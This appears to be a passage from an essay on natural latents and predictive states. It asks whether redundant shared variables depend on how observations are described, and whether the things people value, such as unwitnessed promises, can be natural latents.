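Changing how one part is described, for example by recording one thermometer in Fahrenheit or in an elaborate code, leaves the latent the same as long as no information is lost. This is an advantage over choosing the concept with the shortest description. But a description that mixes the parts can destroy the latent. Suppose someone replaces the two kitchen readings with the first reading and the difference between them. The difference is always zero, so the temperature of the kitchen is no longer redundant, even though the new description contains the same information. An agent that described the world this way would need a reason to prefer separate thermometers, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

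Predictive states avoid this choice because time separates the past from the future, but they still depend on what someone decides to record. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the method's aim as optimal prediction of "our observables". A landlady who recorded only whether the lodger's light was on might get different states.

### Whether people value such variables

Some evidence suggests that different minds tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn new words from a handful of examples, so the children must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. Researchers have also combined parts of different neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common among shared concepts, because a system with limited capacity benefits from small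 mediators and a system with unreliable inputs benefits from redundant variables. This is a reasonable explanation of why people share a concept such as "tree", but they offer it only as an intuition. It also doesn't establish that the things people *value* are natural latents.

Some of the things people care about are probably natural latents, at least approximately. A mass killing leaves graves, empty houses and grieving relatives, so many parts of the world contain evidence of it, even if someone who would be horrified by it never sees that evidence. But people also care about events that leave very little evidence, such as someone keeping a promise that nobody else knew about, or dying alone in pain. If only one part of the world contains any trace of an event, no natural latent between that part and the others can depend on whether the event happened.

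The result depends on which observations the landlady compares. If both parts consist of interviews, a talent for seeming cheerful affects both, and the information they share may be about manner. If one part is the interviews and the other is a private diary, the talent affects only the interviews, and the shared information is more likely to be about the candidate's mood. But to choose the diary for this reason, the landlady must already know that she cares about mood and that a diary is good evidence of it.
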